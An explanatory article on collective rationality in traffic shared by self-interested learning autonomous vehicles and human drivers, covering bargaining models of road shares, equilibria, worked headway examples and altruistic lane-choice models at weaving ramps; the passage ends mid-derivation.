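# Collective rationality in traffic shared by learning autonomous vehicles and human drivers

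## Mixed traffic and the meaning of collective rationality

Mixed traffic is road traffic in which autonomous vehicles (AVs) share the lanes with human-driven vehicles (HVs). Jia Li at Washington State University and Di Chen and Michael Zhang at the University of California, Davis, have argued since 2022 that if every vehicle looks after its own speed, all of them can end up faster without a common goal, payments between drivers or a coordinator. They call this outcome collective rationality. Their evidence came first from game theory, and later from recordings of human drivers and simulated vehicles that learn. Much research on AVs assumes that the vehicles work towards a shared objective, such as reducing congestion or fuel use. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) dropped that assumption, reasoning that people mostly look after themselves, and found no clear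 answer in earlier work to what happens without it.

### Density, flow and headway

Density is the number of vehicles per unit length of lane, and flow is the number that pass a fixed point per hour. Headway is the time gap that a driver or controller keeps behind the vehicle in front. TU Delft's *Variables*, a textbook chapter on traffic flow, gives flow in vehicles per hour as 3,600 divided by the average headway in seconds, so a stream with an average headway of 4 seconds carries 900 vehicles an hour.

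Flow also equals density times speed, and speed usually drops as a road fills. Flow is therefore zero both on an empty road and in a standing jam, and it peaks somewhere between. *Traffic Streams*, a Brigham Young University course text, illustrates this with the Greenshields model of 1934, in which speed falls in a straight line from its free-flow value on an empty road to zero at jam density. Flow then peaks at half the jam density. If vehicles travel at 55 miles per hour on an empty road and traffic jams at 80 vehicles per mile, the peak is 1,100 vehicles per hour. Real roads do not follow the straight line closely, but they do have a maximum flow. Engineers call it capacity, which a University of Idaho glossary defines as the most vehicles one can reasonably expect to cross a section of road in a given time under the prevailing conditions.

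Capacity depends on headways because, once vehicles are bunched, only shorter gaps let more of them through. TU Delft's formula includes in the headway the time a vehicle takes to cover its own length, while drivers and controllers regulate only the gap in front. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) therefore derives capacity from the average time gap, the vehicle length and the free-flow speed. At 90 km/h, a five-metre car covers its own length in 0.2 seconds. Shortening every gap from 1.5 seconds to 1 second at that speed raises a lane's capacity from about 2,120 vehicles an hour to 3,000.

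Car-following is the way a vehicle adjusts its speed and gap to the one ahead. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) distinguishes four pairings of follower and leader among human-driven vehicles (HVs) and autonomous vehicles (AVs): HV behind HV, HV behind AV, AV behind HV and AV behind AV. The pairings matter if vehicles show type sensitivity, keeping a different headway depending on the class of the vehicle in front. Chen et al. (2025) assumed a minimum headway of 1.5 seconds for an HV behind any vehicle, 1.25 seconds for an AV behind an HV, and 1 second for an AV behind another AV, with which it can communicate. They relied on assumptions because they had little data on real AVs.

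Under those assumptions, a lane's capacity depends on the order of the vehicles. If half the vehicles are AVs and they alternate with human-driven vehicles, the average gap is 1.375 seconds and the lane carries about 2,290 vehicles an hour at 90 km/h. If the AVs travel together in long blocks, nearly all of them follow other AVs, so the average gap drops to about 1.25 seconds and the lane carries about 2,480 vehicles an hour, almost 9 per cent more with the same vehicles and drivers. Lyu and colleagues note that Ghiasi and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that capacity varied with the degree of clustering at the same AV share (the percentage of vehicles that are autonomous).

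Vehicles sort themselves mainly by changing lanes. A driver changes lane to go faster, but this also takes up room in the new lane and leaves a gap in the old one, so it affects people who had no say in it. An AV cannot form a block by itself, and its gain from using a lane depends on which other vehicles are in it, so lane choice is a problem for game theory.

### Good and bad equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The traffic engineering counterpart for route choice is Wardrop's user equilibrium of 1952, which *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) describes as a flow in which no driver can cut their travel time by switching routes unilaterally. Under both definitions, an equilibrium can still be a bad outcome.

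The HVs and the AVs can be modeled as two players in a game. Each class can keep to its own part of the road or use all of it. The speeds below are invented and given in km/h, with the HVs' speed first in each cell.

| | AVs keep | AVs roam |
|---|---|---|
| **HVs keep** | 90, 92 | 70, 85 |
| **HVs roam** | 85, 70 | 80, 80 |

If both classes keep to their own parts, neither gains by switching alone, because roaming would drop the HVs from 90 to 85 and the AVs from 92 to 85. This is a Nash equilibrium. Both classes roaming is also an equilibrium, because a class that kept to its own part while the other roamed would drop from 80 to 70. Both classes do worse in this second equilibrium, even though each is making its best choice given what the other does.

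The result depends on the speeds in the two cells where only one class roams. If the lone roamer's speed were 100 instead of 85, keeping apart would no longer be an equilibrium, because each class would go faster by entering the other's space. Both would then roam, and both would end at 80. Self-interest can keep traffic in the good state only if neither class gains by roaming alone. Whether one would gain on a real road depends on headways, gaps and driver behaviour, so it cannot be determined from game theory alone.

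Economists compare such states using two notions that are easy to confuse. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, such as going from 80, 80 to 90, 92. A state is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain any more without somebody else losing. Identifying an improvement only requires comparing a state with the starting point, whereas efficiency depends on all the available alternatives.

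A state can be an improvement without being efficient, or the reverse. A change from 80, 80 to 82, 81 would be an improvement but still inefficient if 90, 92 was possible. Suppose instead that keeping apart gave the HVs 75 and the AVs 95. That state would be efficient, because every other cell is worse for the AVs, but it would still be a loss for human drivers used to 80. The state in which both roam would also be efficient, though it would not be an improvement on any other state.

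This last case occurs in the literature. According to *Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2024), full mixing is the only equilibrium when the two classes cannot agree on any division of the road, and it is Pareto-efficient. Neither class has gained anything, but no better arrangement was available. In the 2025 simulation paper, Chen and colleagues blur the distinction in the other direction by counting a result as Pareto-efficient if neither class is slower, within a tolerance, than in a baseline run without learning. This tests whether either class lost speed, not whether another arrangement would have been faster for both.

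### What the term covers

The concept comes from Li, Chen and Zhang (2022), *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory*, in which two classes of vehicle bargain over the width of the road. In their model, traffic is either mixed, with both classes interspersed at one speed, or separated, with each class in its own part of the road. Collective rationality means that self-interested classes of vehicle reach a Pareto-efficient separated equilibrium. The 2024 paper calls this "collective cooperativeness" and uses "cooperation" for spatial patterns that benefit the traffic as a whole, though neither word implies that any driver intends to help another.

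Some sources define collective rationality more loosely. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, first associate it with reaching Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria in general, and restrict it to separated ones only in their appendix. Without that restriction, traffic too dense to divide would count as collectively rational simply for being in its only equilibrium. TRAC's *Fostering Collective Rationality Among Self-Interested Agents*, a project summary from a transportation research centre in Washington State, uses a different standard, describing decisions that "maximize overall, shared benefits". Speeds of 60 for the HVs and 130 for the AVs have a higher total than 90 and 92, but the human drivers would be slower and so would not share the benefit.

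Collective rationality has a broader meaning outside traffic research. In *Collective Rationality*, Weirich (2009) calls a group's act collectively rational if the acts of its members are rational, and treats efficiency as a goal. Peterson points out in a review of the book that, in Weirich's account, rational individuals may still fail to achieve the most for the group because each controls only their own acts.

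That last difficulty applies to traffic too. The players in the 2022 model are whole classes, but individual vehicles make the driving decisions. Even if the HVs as a class have no reason to depart from an arrangement, a single HV might still have reason to move into the AVs' lanes. The model is also played once, at the scale of the whole stream. Chen and colleagues concede that it therefore cannot show whether individual vehicles, following and overtaking one another over time, would ever reach the good equilibrium, which is why they turned to vehicles that learn.

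### How a vehicle learns, and what changes when many do

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. For an AV choosing lanes, the state could be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the actions could be moving left, moving right or staying put, and the reward could be its speed. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

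One common method works through Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose an AV values a move to the left at 10, receives a reward of 12 and lands in a state whose best action it values at 20. With γ = 0.9, the target value is 12 + 0.9 × 20 = 30. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 10 to 12. A road has far too many states to list in a table, so deep reinforcement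 learning uses a neural network to estimate the values.

This kind of learning works best when the same action in the same state keeps leading to the same results on average, which may no longer hold when others are learning too. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), an overview of multi-agent reinforcement learning, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but the best reply changes as the opponent learns. Researchers call this the moving target problem. On a road, one AV may learn that the left lane is fast because few others use it. When the others learn the same thing, the lane fills up and the first AV's estimate is out of date, although it has done nothing differently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the moving target problem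 removes the guarantees that single-agent algorithms will converge. An AV also has trouble telling whether it sped up because of its own lane change or because someone ahead moved out of the way.

Even learners that settle may do so on an inefficient outcome. Agents usually begin by acting more or less at random, so suppose each class in the table faces an opponent that keeps or roams with equal probability. The HVs then average 80 by keeping and 82.5 by roaming, while the AVs average 81 and 82.5. Both classes would first learn to roam, and once both roam, neither has a reason to stop. Slightly different speeds would lead both to keep instead. Maisonhaute and colleagues note more generally that agents maximising their own rewards may not produce an efficient collective outcome. In most of the traffic simulations, only the AVs learn, while the HVs follow fixed driver models. This removes one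 source of instability, but the simulated humans never adapt.

### Whose speed goes into the reward

The designer of an AV's reward can make it system-level, based on the performance of the traffic as a whole (for instance, the average speed of all vehicles), or self-interested, based on the AV's own speed. "Self-interested" here describes which quantities are in the reward formula, not a psychological trait.

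An AV might save 5 seconds by pulling into a gap but delay each of ten vehicles behind it by 1 second. The total delay of 10 seconds is the marginal cost of the manoeuvre, the extra travel time it imposes on everyone else. A self-interested reward leaves out this delay and favours pulling in, while a system-level reward includes it and favours staying put.

Many researchers have followed the second design, using AVs to regulate the traffic around them. Chen and colleagues observe that the gains often come at the expense of the AVs themselves, and it is hard to see why a private buyer would choose a car that gives way to shorten other people's journeys. AVs designed to lower the total cost to everyone do not always do so, either. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) analysed route choice when AVs minimise that total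 cost and human drivers minimise their own travel time. They derived conditions under which adding such AVs lowers the total cost, leaves it unchanged or raises it, since the human drivers choose their own routes in response.

Manufacturers are more likely to sell AVs with a self-interested reward, because it requires no sacrifice from the owner. Nothing in that reward protects human drivers, so any benefit to them would have to come from how the vehicles interact. The 2025 paper acknowledges that simulations and field experiments have already linked badly designed AVs to lower capacity, unstable traffic and harm to HVs.

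## A bargaining game between two classes of vehicle

Li and colleagues were the first to argue that human drivers might gain from purely self-interested AVs. They used a bargaining game in which no vehicle learns.

### Rabbits, slugs and shares of the road

Early models of traffic with several classes of vehicle described two conditions. In free flow, each class drove at its own preferred speed, and in congestion, all classes drove at the same speed. Chen, Li and Zhang (2024) object in *Estimate Collective Cooperativeness of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow* that the boundary between the two conditions was somewhat arbitrary. The modeller had to fix it in advance because the drivers in these models made no choices.

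In *A Behavioral Theory of Multi-Lane Traffic Flow Part II*, Daganzo (1999) had drivers choose their lanes. His "rabbits" want to go fast and his "slugs" have a lower top speed. (Part I uses the terms aggressive and timid drivers.) In "2-pipe" traffic, the rabbits use the passing lane, where they accept short headways, and the slugs stay in the shoulder lane. In "1-pipe" traffic, every lane moves at the same speed. Traffic changes from 2-pipe to 1-pipe when the passing lane slows to the slugs' top speed. The rabbits then have nobody to overtake, so they stop following closely and spread over all the lanes. Daganzo conjectured that vehicles merging from an on-ramp could trigger this change.

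Li and colleagues kept the pipes in their 2022 model but gave a different reason for them. Rabbits and slugs separate because they prefer different speeds. In the 2022 model, two classes with the same desired speed can still gain by separating, because of the gaps they leave between vehicles.

Models that came between the two replaced lanes with a continuous division of the road. Logghe and Immers (2008), in *Multi-class kinematic wave theory of traffic flow*, introduced a factor for the share of the road's width that each class takes. As Chen and colleagues describe it, trucks in that model squeeze into as few lanes as they can without slowing down, and cars take the rest. In 2017, Qian and colleagues reinterpreted the factor as the proportion of the road for which the classes compete. Both models gave only one outcome for each combination of densities. Li and colleagues thought this assumption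 was too strong, since cars and trucks might also fail to agree on any division, and a model with real bargaining can have several outcomes.

### Bids and speeds

The HVs are class 1 and the AVs are class 2. Their densities per kilometre of lane, ρ₁ and ρ₂, are averages over the whole width of the road. Each class implicitly bids for a road share, p₁ or p₂, which is a fraction of that width between 0 and 1. A bid represents how much of the road the drivers of a class try to occupy, which in practice depends on factors such as aggressiveness and lane preference.

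If the bids add up to 1 or less, they are compatible, and each class gets its own part of the road. Squeezing a class into a fraction pᵢ of the width raises its density there to ρᵢ/pᵢ. The class then drives at uᵢ(ρᵢ/pᵢ), where the function uᵢ gives the speed of class i at each density when it has only its own kind around it. If the bids add up to more than 1, the classes fail to agree, mix across the whole road and all drive at a common speed u\*. The payoff to class i is therefore:

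Uᵢ = uᵢ(ρᵢ/pᵢ) if p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 (separated state)

Uᵢ = u\*(ρ₁, ρ₂) if p₁ + p₂ > 1 (mixed state)

The mixed speed does not depend on the bids, so a class gets the same result whether it bids for 70 per cent of the road or all of it, provided the other class's bid is large enough to clash with either.

To find u\*, let dᵢⱼ(u) be the length of lane that a vehicle of class i takes up behind a vehicle of class j at speed u, counting its own length and the gap in front. (The papers write this as 1/uᵢⱼ⁻¹(u), the inverse of the density at which class i drives at speed u behind class j.) If the order of the vehicles is random, a vehicle of class i has one of class j in front of it with probability ρⱼ/ρ_tot, where ρ_tot = ρ₁ + ρ₂. A kilometre of lane then holds ρᵢρⱼ/ρ_tot pairs of that kind. All the spacings together have to fill the lane exactly:

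(1/ρ_tot) [ρ₁² d₁₁(u\*) + ρ₁ρ₂ d₁₂(u\*) + ρ₁ρ₂ d₂₁(u\*) + ρ₂² d₂₂(u\*)] = 1

Spacings grow with speed, so only one speed fits. In *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Hussain, Ghiasi and Li (2016) had used the same averaging over four kinds of pair, but with headways instead of spacings, to calculate the capacity of a mixed lane.

### What each class needs, and what is left over

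In the separated state a class follows only its own kind. The smallest share at which it can still drive at the mixed speed is:

pᵢ\* = ρᵢ/uᵢ⁻¹(u\*) = ρᵢ dᵢᵢ(u\*)

With less than this a class would do better to mix, and with more it would do worse. If p₁\* + p₂\* is greater than 1, no division of the road satisfies both classes, so the mixed state is the only equilibrium. If the sum is below 1, some road is left over. Li and colleagues call it the cooperation surplus:

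s = 1 − p₁\* − p₂\*

The classes can split the surplus in any proportion. With a surplus split factor λ between 0 and 1, the HVs get p₁ = p₁\* + λs and the AVs get p₂ = p₂\* + (1 − λ)s. Every split is a Nash equilibrium, because a class that asked for more would make the bids incompatible and drop back to u\*, and one that asked for less would crowd its own vehicles without any benefit. Every split is also Pareto-efficient, because a class can only gain width that the other loses. Theory does not determine λ, so later studies estimate it from recorded and simulated traffic. In Logghe and Immers's model, trucks take only what they need and leave the rest to the cars, which corresponds to giving the cars the entire surplus.

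### Where the surplus comes from

The definition of s does not make it obvious which vehicles produce a surplus. Rewriting it in terms of spacings helps. This step comes from none of the papers, but it needs only the two formulas above. The minimum shares add up to ρ₁d₁₁ + ρ₂d₂₂. Replace the 1 in the definition of s with the left-hand side of the equation for u\*, subtract the minimum shares, and most of the terms cancel:

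s = (ρ₁ρ₂/ρ_tot)(d₁₂ + d₂₁ − d₁₁ − d₂₂)

All spacings are taken at the mixed speed. The bracket gives the length of lane saved by rearranging two unlike pairs (an HV behind an AV and an AV behind an HV) into two like pairs (an HV behind an HV and an AV behind an AV). The factor in front is the number of such exchanges available per kilometre. The surplus is positive only if the unlike pairs need more room than the like pairs.

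A surplus requires at least one class to follow AVs and HVs at different headways. In the opening illustration of their 2025 simulation paper, Chen and colleagues describe type sensitivity as AVs having a smaller desired headway than HVs. That difference alone does not create a surplus. If the AVs keep the smaller headway behind every leader, d₂₁ equals d₂₂. If the HVs do not distinguish between leaders either, d₁₂ equals d₁₁, and the bracket is zero.

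*Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) contains both cases, although its subject is road capacity. In one of its capacity models, AVs can follow closely behind any vehicle, so their order doesn't matter and the surplus is zero. In the other, they can follow closely only behind another AV and otherwise keep the same distance as a human driver, so each exchange saves the difference between the two distances.

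### A worked example

In this example, a road has 34 vehicles per kilometre of lane, half of them AVs. Each vehicle takes up 7 metres when stopped, plus its headway times its speed when moving. The headways are again 1.5 seconds for an HV, 1.25 seconds for an AV behind an HV and 1 second for an AV behind an AV.

With 34 vehicles on a kilometre, the average spacing is 29.4 metres. If the vehicles are in random order, all four kinds of pair are equally common, so the average headway is 1.3125 seconds. The speed of the mixed traffic is then (29.4 − 7)/1.3125, or about 17.1 metres per second (61 km/h).

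At that speed, an HV behind an HV takes up 32.6 metres and an AV behind an AV takes up 24.1. There are 17 of each class per kilometre, so the minimum shares of the road are 0.554 for the HVs and 0.409 for the AVs, which leaves a surplus of 3.6 per cent. The spacing formula gives the same figure. In each kilometre of lane, 8.5 exchanges are possible, and each saves 4.3 metres because an AV that had been following an HV now follows another AV, with a time gap a quarter of a second shorter.

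If 65 per cent of the surplus goes to the HVs, they have 57.8 per cent of the road and drive at 18.0 metres per second, while the AVs have 42.2 per cent and drive at 17.8. Compared with the mixed state, the HVs are roughly 5 per cent faster and the AVs roughly 4 per cent. Neither class has changed its headways, and the HVs gain even though the AVs' reward has no term for human drivers.

The result is sensitive to the headway that AVs keep behind human drivers. The table varies only this headway. The last column gives the speed when the two classes are separated and split the road so that both drive equally fast.

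| AV headway behind an HV (s) | Mixed speed (m/s) | Surplus | Separated speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18.9 | −4.0% | 17.9 |
| 1.0 | 17.9 | 0 | 17.9 |
| 1.25 | 17.1 | 3.6% | 17.9 |
| 1.5 | 16.3 | 6.9% | 17.9 |

Only the mixed speed changes from row to row. The separated speed stays the same because AVs that have their own part of the road never follow an HV. The surplus therefore measures how much road space mixing wastes, and a large surplus is not desirable in itself. If AVs kept 1 second behind every vehicle, all drivers would travel at 17.9 metres per second without any sorting, and cooperation would add nothing. The case for collective rationality is strongest when AVs are cautious behind human drivers.

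The surplus also depends on how many vehicles of each class there are. With one AV in ten at the same total density, it shrinks to 1.2 per cent, because fewer AVs mean fewer exchanges. It also shrinks in heavy traffic. At 100 vehicles per kilometre the mixed speed is only 2.3 metres per second, so an extra quarter of a second of headway adds only about half a metre of spacing. The surplus falls to 1.4 per cent at that density and to zero at a standstill. This decline with congestion comes from measuring type sensitivity in seconds. Li and colleagues' original version scaled every speed function from one reference curve, which keeps the ratios between the spacings the same at all speeds. Lyu and colleagues likewise find that grouping current AVs helps mainly at medium and high speeds.

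### Why a surplus does not guarantee cooperation

If both classes bid for the whole road, their bids add up to 2, so traffic mixes and everyone drives at 17.1 metres per second. The HVs can't do better by lowering their bid, because any bid above zero still overlaps with the AVs' bid and leaves traffic mixed, while a bid of zero leaves the HVs with no road. The same is true for the AVs. The mixed state is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though another arrangement would be better for both classes.

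Less extreme bids can have the same effect. If the HVs bid 0.60 and the AVs bid 0.45, the total is 1.05 and the classes mix. The HVs could make the bids compatible by lowering theirs to 0.55, but that is just below the 0.554 they need to match the mixed speed. The AVs could lower theirs to 0.40, but that is below their minimum of 0.409. Neither class has a reason to lower its bid. But with bids of 0.58 and 0.44, the HVs would gain by lowering theirs to 0.56, so the mixed state would not hold. In general, the mixed state holds when each class claims its own minimum plus at least the entire surplus.

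Li and colleagues summarise the structure as two types of Nash equilibrium, one of which is always Pareto-efficient. That is the separated type; the mixed type is efficient only when there is no surplus. An announcement for Washington State University's *Transportation Engineering Seminar* makes a stronger claim, that "under mild conditions" agents "can always attain" efficient equilibria even if they are all self-interested. An efficient equilibrium always exists in the model, but this does not show that traffic will reach it.

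Later restatements of the game make it easy to miss that a surplus doesn't guarantee separation. In the 2025 simulation paper and the appendix to Zhou and colleagues' study, the payoff depends on whether the *minimum shares* add up to more than 1, rather than on whether the bids do. The 2025 paper presents this as the payoff once the players have settled into an equilibrium. If it were read as the rules of the game, any surplus would automatically produce separation, and readers would miss the bad equilibrium. The same paper calls a positive surplus a necessary condition for collective rationality, which is the safer reading. Similarly, the 2024 paper counts traffic as cooperative only if there is a surplus and the classes are actually in the separated state.

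The payoffs do favour cooperation in one respect. In the separated state, with both classes getting some of the surplus, a class that changes its bid gets slower. In the mixed state, a class can lower its bid without getting slower as long as the two bids still clash, because u\* stays the same. If the AVs' bid drifted by chance from 1 to 0.43, the HVs would gain by taking the remaining 0.57. Random experimentation can therefore lead traffic out of the mixed state more easily than out of the separated one. This argument applies only to the abstract game, and the bids of a whole class may not drift this way on a road.

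### The speed policy and the lane policy

Li and colleagues also propose a speed policy that, according to the 2022 paper, guarantees that the equilibrium that traffic reaches is Pareto-efficient in all regimes. Li, Chen and Zhang (2022) repeat the proposal in an open project report on the same model, *Design Autonomous Vehicle Behaviors in Heterogeneous Traffic Flow*, and add empirical evidence on the model's assumptions.

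A guarantee of this kind has to rule out the deadlock, and making mixed traffic slower would not be enough. Under the payoffs above, a class that faces a bid for the whole road has no better option than mixing, however slow mixed traffic becomes. Something has to limit the bids, though limiting one class's bid would be sufficient. If the AVs' software kept them from claiming more than 44 per cent of the road in the worked example, the HVs' best reply would be to take the other 56 per cent. The HVs would then drive at 17.3 metres per second and the AVs at 18.9. Both classes would benefit, but the AVs would get most of the gain, so it matters who sets the limit and at what level.

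The paper also goes beyond describing equilibria when it applies a lane policy to the model. Li and colleagues report that mixed traffic may then behave counterintuitively even though all the agents are rational. The headways in the worked example can produce such a result. If one lane of a three-lane road is reserved for AVs, and AVs can still use the other two, they spread out until all the lanes are equally fast, with about four fifths of them in the reserved lane. Everyone then drives at 17.6 metres per second, up from 17.1. Human drivers go faster despite losing a third of the road because most of the AVs that used to leave long gaps behind them have moved to the reserved lane.

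On a two-lane road, the same rule hurts human drivers. The AVs all stay in their own lane and drive at 22.4 metres per second, while the HVs crowd into the other and drive at 14.9. Average speed rises from 17.1 to 18.7, so a planner who looked only at the average would approve. Hussain and colleagues optimised the throughput of the whole freeway. Whenever their method moves all the AVs into a reserved lane of a congested two-lane road, the capacity of the remaining lane drops to 2,000 vehicles an hour, the level for human drivers alone. The AVs' lane gains more than the other lane loses, but the human drivers in the other lane don't share in that gain.

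Their results are also relevant to the spacing condition. Hussain and colleagues compared AVs that kept a headway of either 1.2 or 1.8 seconds in pairs with a human driver. In both cases, AVs kept 0.45 seconds behind other AVs, and humans kept 1.8 seconds behind each other. The 1.8-second AVs justified a reserved lane over a wider range of AV shares, from 21 to 90 per cent compared with 30 to 81 per cent, because mixed pairs then waste more room and separating the two classes saves more.

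### A road that divides into any fraction

The bargaining model lets the classes divide the road's width at any point, but real roads are divided into lanes. In the worked example, the HVs' share has to be between 0.554 and 0.591 for neither class to lose. On a two-lane road, the only way to share whole lanes gives the HVs 0.5, which is too little. Roads with three, four or six lanes also have no whole-lane split within the range. Five lanes come close, but giving the HVs three of them leaves the AVs with 0.40, slightly less than the 0.409 they need. The smallest road with a suitable split has seven lanes in one direction, four for the HVs and three for the AVs.

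Even so, a surplus of a few per cent is possible, because the classes do not need to separate completely. On the two-lane road, suppose that one lane contains only HVs, about 30 per kilometre, and the other contains all the AVs and the remaining 4 HVs per kilometre. Both lanes then move at 17.7 metres per second, about three quarters of the way from the mixed speed to the fully separated one. The model has only a fully mixed and a fully separated state, so it cannot represent this arrangement, even though both classes are better off in it than when fully mixed.

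Chen and colleagues deal with the problem by defining a road share more loosely. They treat the endlessly divisible road as an abstraction and write that a share need not correspond to a number of lanes. It instead measures how efficiently a class uses the road, inferred from the class's speed and density. By this measure, the two-lane arrangement gives the HVs an effective share of 57.1 per cent and the AVs 42.0 per cent. Both are above the minimum, and a little under 1 per cent of the road is wasted. The looser definition makes the model applicable to real traffic, but the vehicles could no longer bargain over a road share directly.

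The model also leaves out any ordering of vehicles along a lane beyond random mixing. AVs that travel in long blocks within a single lane avoid following HVs, so they save as much space as AVs with part of the road to themselves. Drivers could therefore gain much of the surplus without the two classes separating sideways. Chen and colleagues list the lack of car-following and lane-changing among the model's main simplifications.

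### A single round of bargaining

Both classes bid once and at the same time, so neither knows the other's bid in advance. If they bid in turn, the order would matter a good deal. If the AVs could bid first and stick to it, they would claim just under 0.446, their minimum plus the whole surplus. The HVs would still do slightly better by accepting what was left than by forcing the two classes to mix. The AVs would then drive at about 19.2 metres per second and the HVs at barely more than their original 17.1. If the HVs moved first, they would drive at about 18.5 and the AVs would gain next to nothing. Both outcomes count as collectively rational, but human drivers would notice a benefit only if the HVs moved first.

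A single round also leaves out the vehicles that constantly enter and leave a freeway, and any division of the road has to last despite this turnover.

### Classes that act as one player

The game assumes that each class can compare the mixed and separated states and choose between them, although an individual driver can only compare lanes. Zhou and colleagues also represent each class by a single agent, and they list this as a limitation of their framework because it cannot capture differences between drivers or the interactions of individual vehicles.

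Once the classes have separated, vehicles choosing lanes for their own benefit do surprisingly little harm. When 65 per cent of the surplus goes to the HVs, they travel 0.2 metres per second faster than the AVs, so a single AV would gain by crossing to their part of the road, whatever the AVs had agreed to as a class. But after fewer than one AV in 200 has crossed, both parts run at 17.9 metres per second and no AV gains by crossing. Even if the HVs had taken the entire surplus, about 3 per cent of the AVs would cross and the speeds would even out at nearly the same level. If vehicles can change lanes freely and both classes want the same speed, their lane changes determine how the surplus is split, whatever λ the classes bargained for.

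It is harder to explain how the vehicles reach the separated state. In steady traffic, all vehicles in a lane drive at the same speed, so an HV and an AV would rank two lanes in the same order. If one lane happens to fill with AVs, it becomes faster because they follow each other closely, and both the AVs and the HVs in the other lane would gain speed by moving into it. Moving to the faster lane evens out the speeds of the lanes, but it gives no vehicle a reason to join its own class. In the model, the classes separate because a whole class moves at once and experiences the full effect of its move.

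At 17.9 metres per second, an HV that moves in among the AVs takes up 33.9 metres of lane and makes the AV behind it drop back another 4.5 metres. Every vehicle in the lane slows slightly to make room, and the HV bears only a small share of the total slowdown.

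## Lane-choice models in which some autonomous vehicles weigh the cost to others

In the bargaining model, vehicles have no reason to consider the delay they cause others. Ruolin Li of the University of Southern California (not the Jia Li of the bargaining game) and co-authors study AVs that do consider it. Their models cover ramps and junctions, where one driver's choice of lane obstructs other drivers.

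### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how much a person cares about other people's outcomes relative to their own. It is an angle θ. At 0 degrees only one's own outcome matters, at 90 degrees only the collective one does, and at negative angles a person would accept a loss to make others worse off. Kexin Wang, Haohui He and Ruolin Li, in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, turn the angle into an effective cost, which a vehicle minimises when it chooses an action a:

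J̃ₐ(θ) = cos θ · Jₐ + sin θ · Mₐ

Jₐ is the vehicle's own delay. Mₐ is the increase in total delay when one more vehicle chooses a, which includes both that vehicle's own delay and the delay it adds for others. An AV at 90 degrees therefore gives its own passengers' delay the same weight as anyone else's.

Suppose that staying in lane delays an AV by 10 seconds and the others by 2, while moving over delays it by 8 seconds and the others by 6. Staying then gives Jₐ = 10 and Mₐ = 12, and moving over gives Jₐ = 8 and Mₐ = 14. A selfish AV moves over, an AV at 90 degrees stays, and the two options tie for an AV at 45 degrees.

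### Staying in lane or moving over

A weaving ramp is a stretch of highway where an on-ramp comes just before an off-ramp, so entering and exiting vehicles must cross paths. In the model, lane 1 is next to the ramps and lane 2 is farther away. Entering vehicles merge into lane 1, and exiting vehicles cross it from lane 2. Only the through vehicles already in lane 1 can choose whether to stay among the crossing traffic or bypass it by moving to lane 2.

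He, Wang and Li (2025), in *To Stay or to Bypass*, modelled this choice for selfish drivers. *A Game Theoretic Macroscopic Model of Bypassing at Traffic Diverges* (2018) had done the same for places where a highway splits. The cost of each option has two parts. One grows with the flow in the lane, and the other grows with the product of the flows that have to merge. Let x be the share of lane 1's through vehicles that stay, and let n_in, n_out and n₂ be the shares of entering, exiting and lane-2 through vehicles in the rest of the traffic. With the coefficients in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, the costs are:

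J_stay = 1.255x + 1.138n_out + n_in + x(n_out + n_in)

J_bypass = 2.384(1 − x) + n₂ + (1 − x)(n₂ + 3.094n_out)

These coefficients are relative costs, not times in seconds. The largest, 3.094, is for the conflict between vehicles moving into lane 2 and exiting vehicles moving out of it. Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients to 415 runs of the traffic simulator SUMO. The predicted share of stayers was off by 1 to 1.6 per cent on average under the original conditions, and by up to 11 per cent after a change in speed limits. Wang and colleagues note that the formulas suit freely moving traffic and do not capture queues, so their study of bottleneck congestion is of little use for understanding actual jams.

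As x rises, the cost of staying rises and the cost of bypassing falls, so the two can be equal at only one value of x, which is the selfish equilibrium. For example, if half of the other traffic is through vehicles in lane 2, a quarter is entering and a quarter is exiting, both costs are 1.71 when 66.9 per cent of the vehicles stay.

The social optimum is the value of x with the lowest total cost for everyone on the stretch. In the example it is 74.3 per cent. Too many selfish drivers move over, because they ignore the delay they cause in lane 2. (The total gives lane 1's through vehicles and the rest of the traffic equal weight, whatever their actual numbers, so the exact optimum shouldn't be taken too literally.)

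### The two transition points

Here p is the AV share among the through vehicles in lane 1, the only vehicles that can choose a lane. In the first of the study's two designs, a central controller assigns these AVs to lanes to minimise total delay, and the HVs respond selfishly.

Suppose 30 per cent are AVs and the controller keeps all of them in lane 1. If that makes lane 1 slower than lane 2, HVs move over until the costs are equal again, which happens when 66.9 per cent of all the vehicles stay. The AVs have only replaced HVs that would have stayed, so the total delay is unchanged. The delay remains the same until p reaches the first transition point, p₁, where no HVs are left in lane 1 to offset the AVs. Beyond p₁, each additional AV that stays raises x and lowers the total delay. At the second point, p₂, x reaches the optimum, and the controller sends any further AVs to lane 2.

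In other words, p₁ is the share of vehicles that stay in the selfish equilibrium and p₂ is the share that stay at the optimum. If the costs are written as J_stay = K_s x + B_s and J_bypass = K_b(1 − x) + B_b, then:

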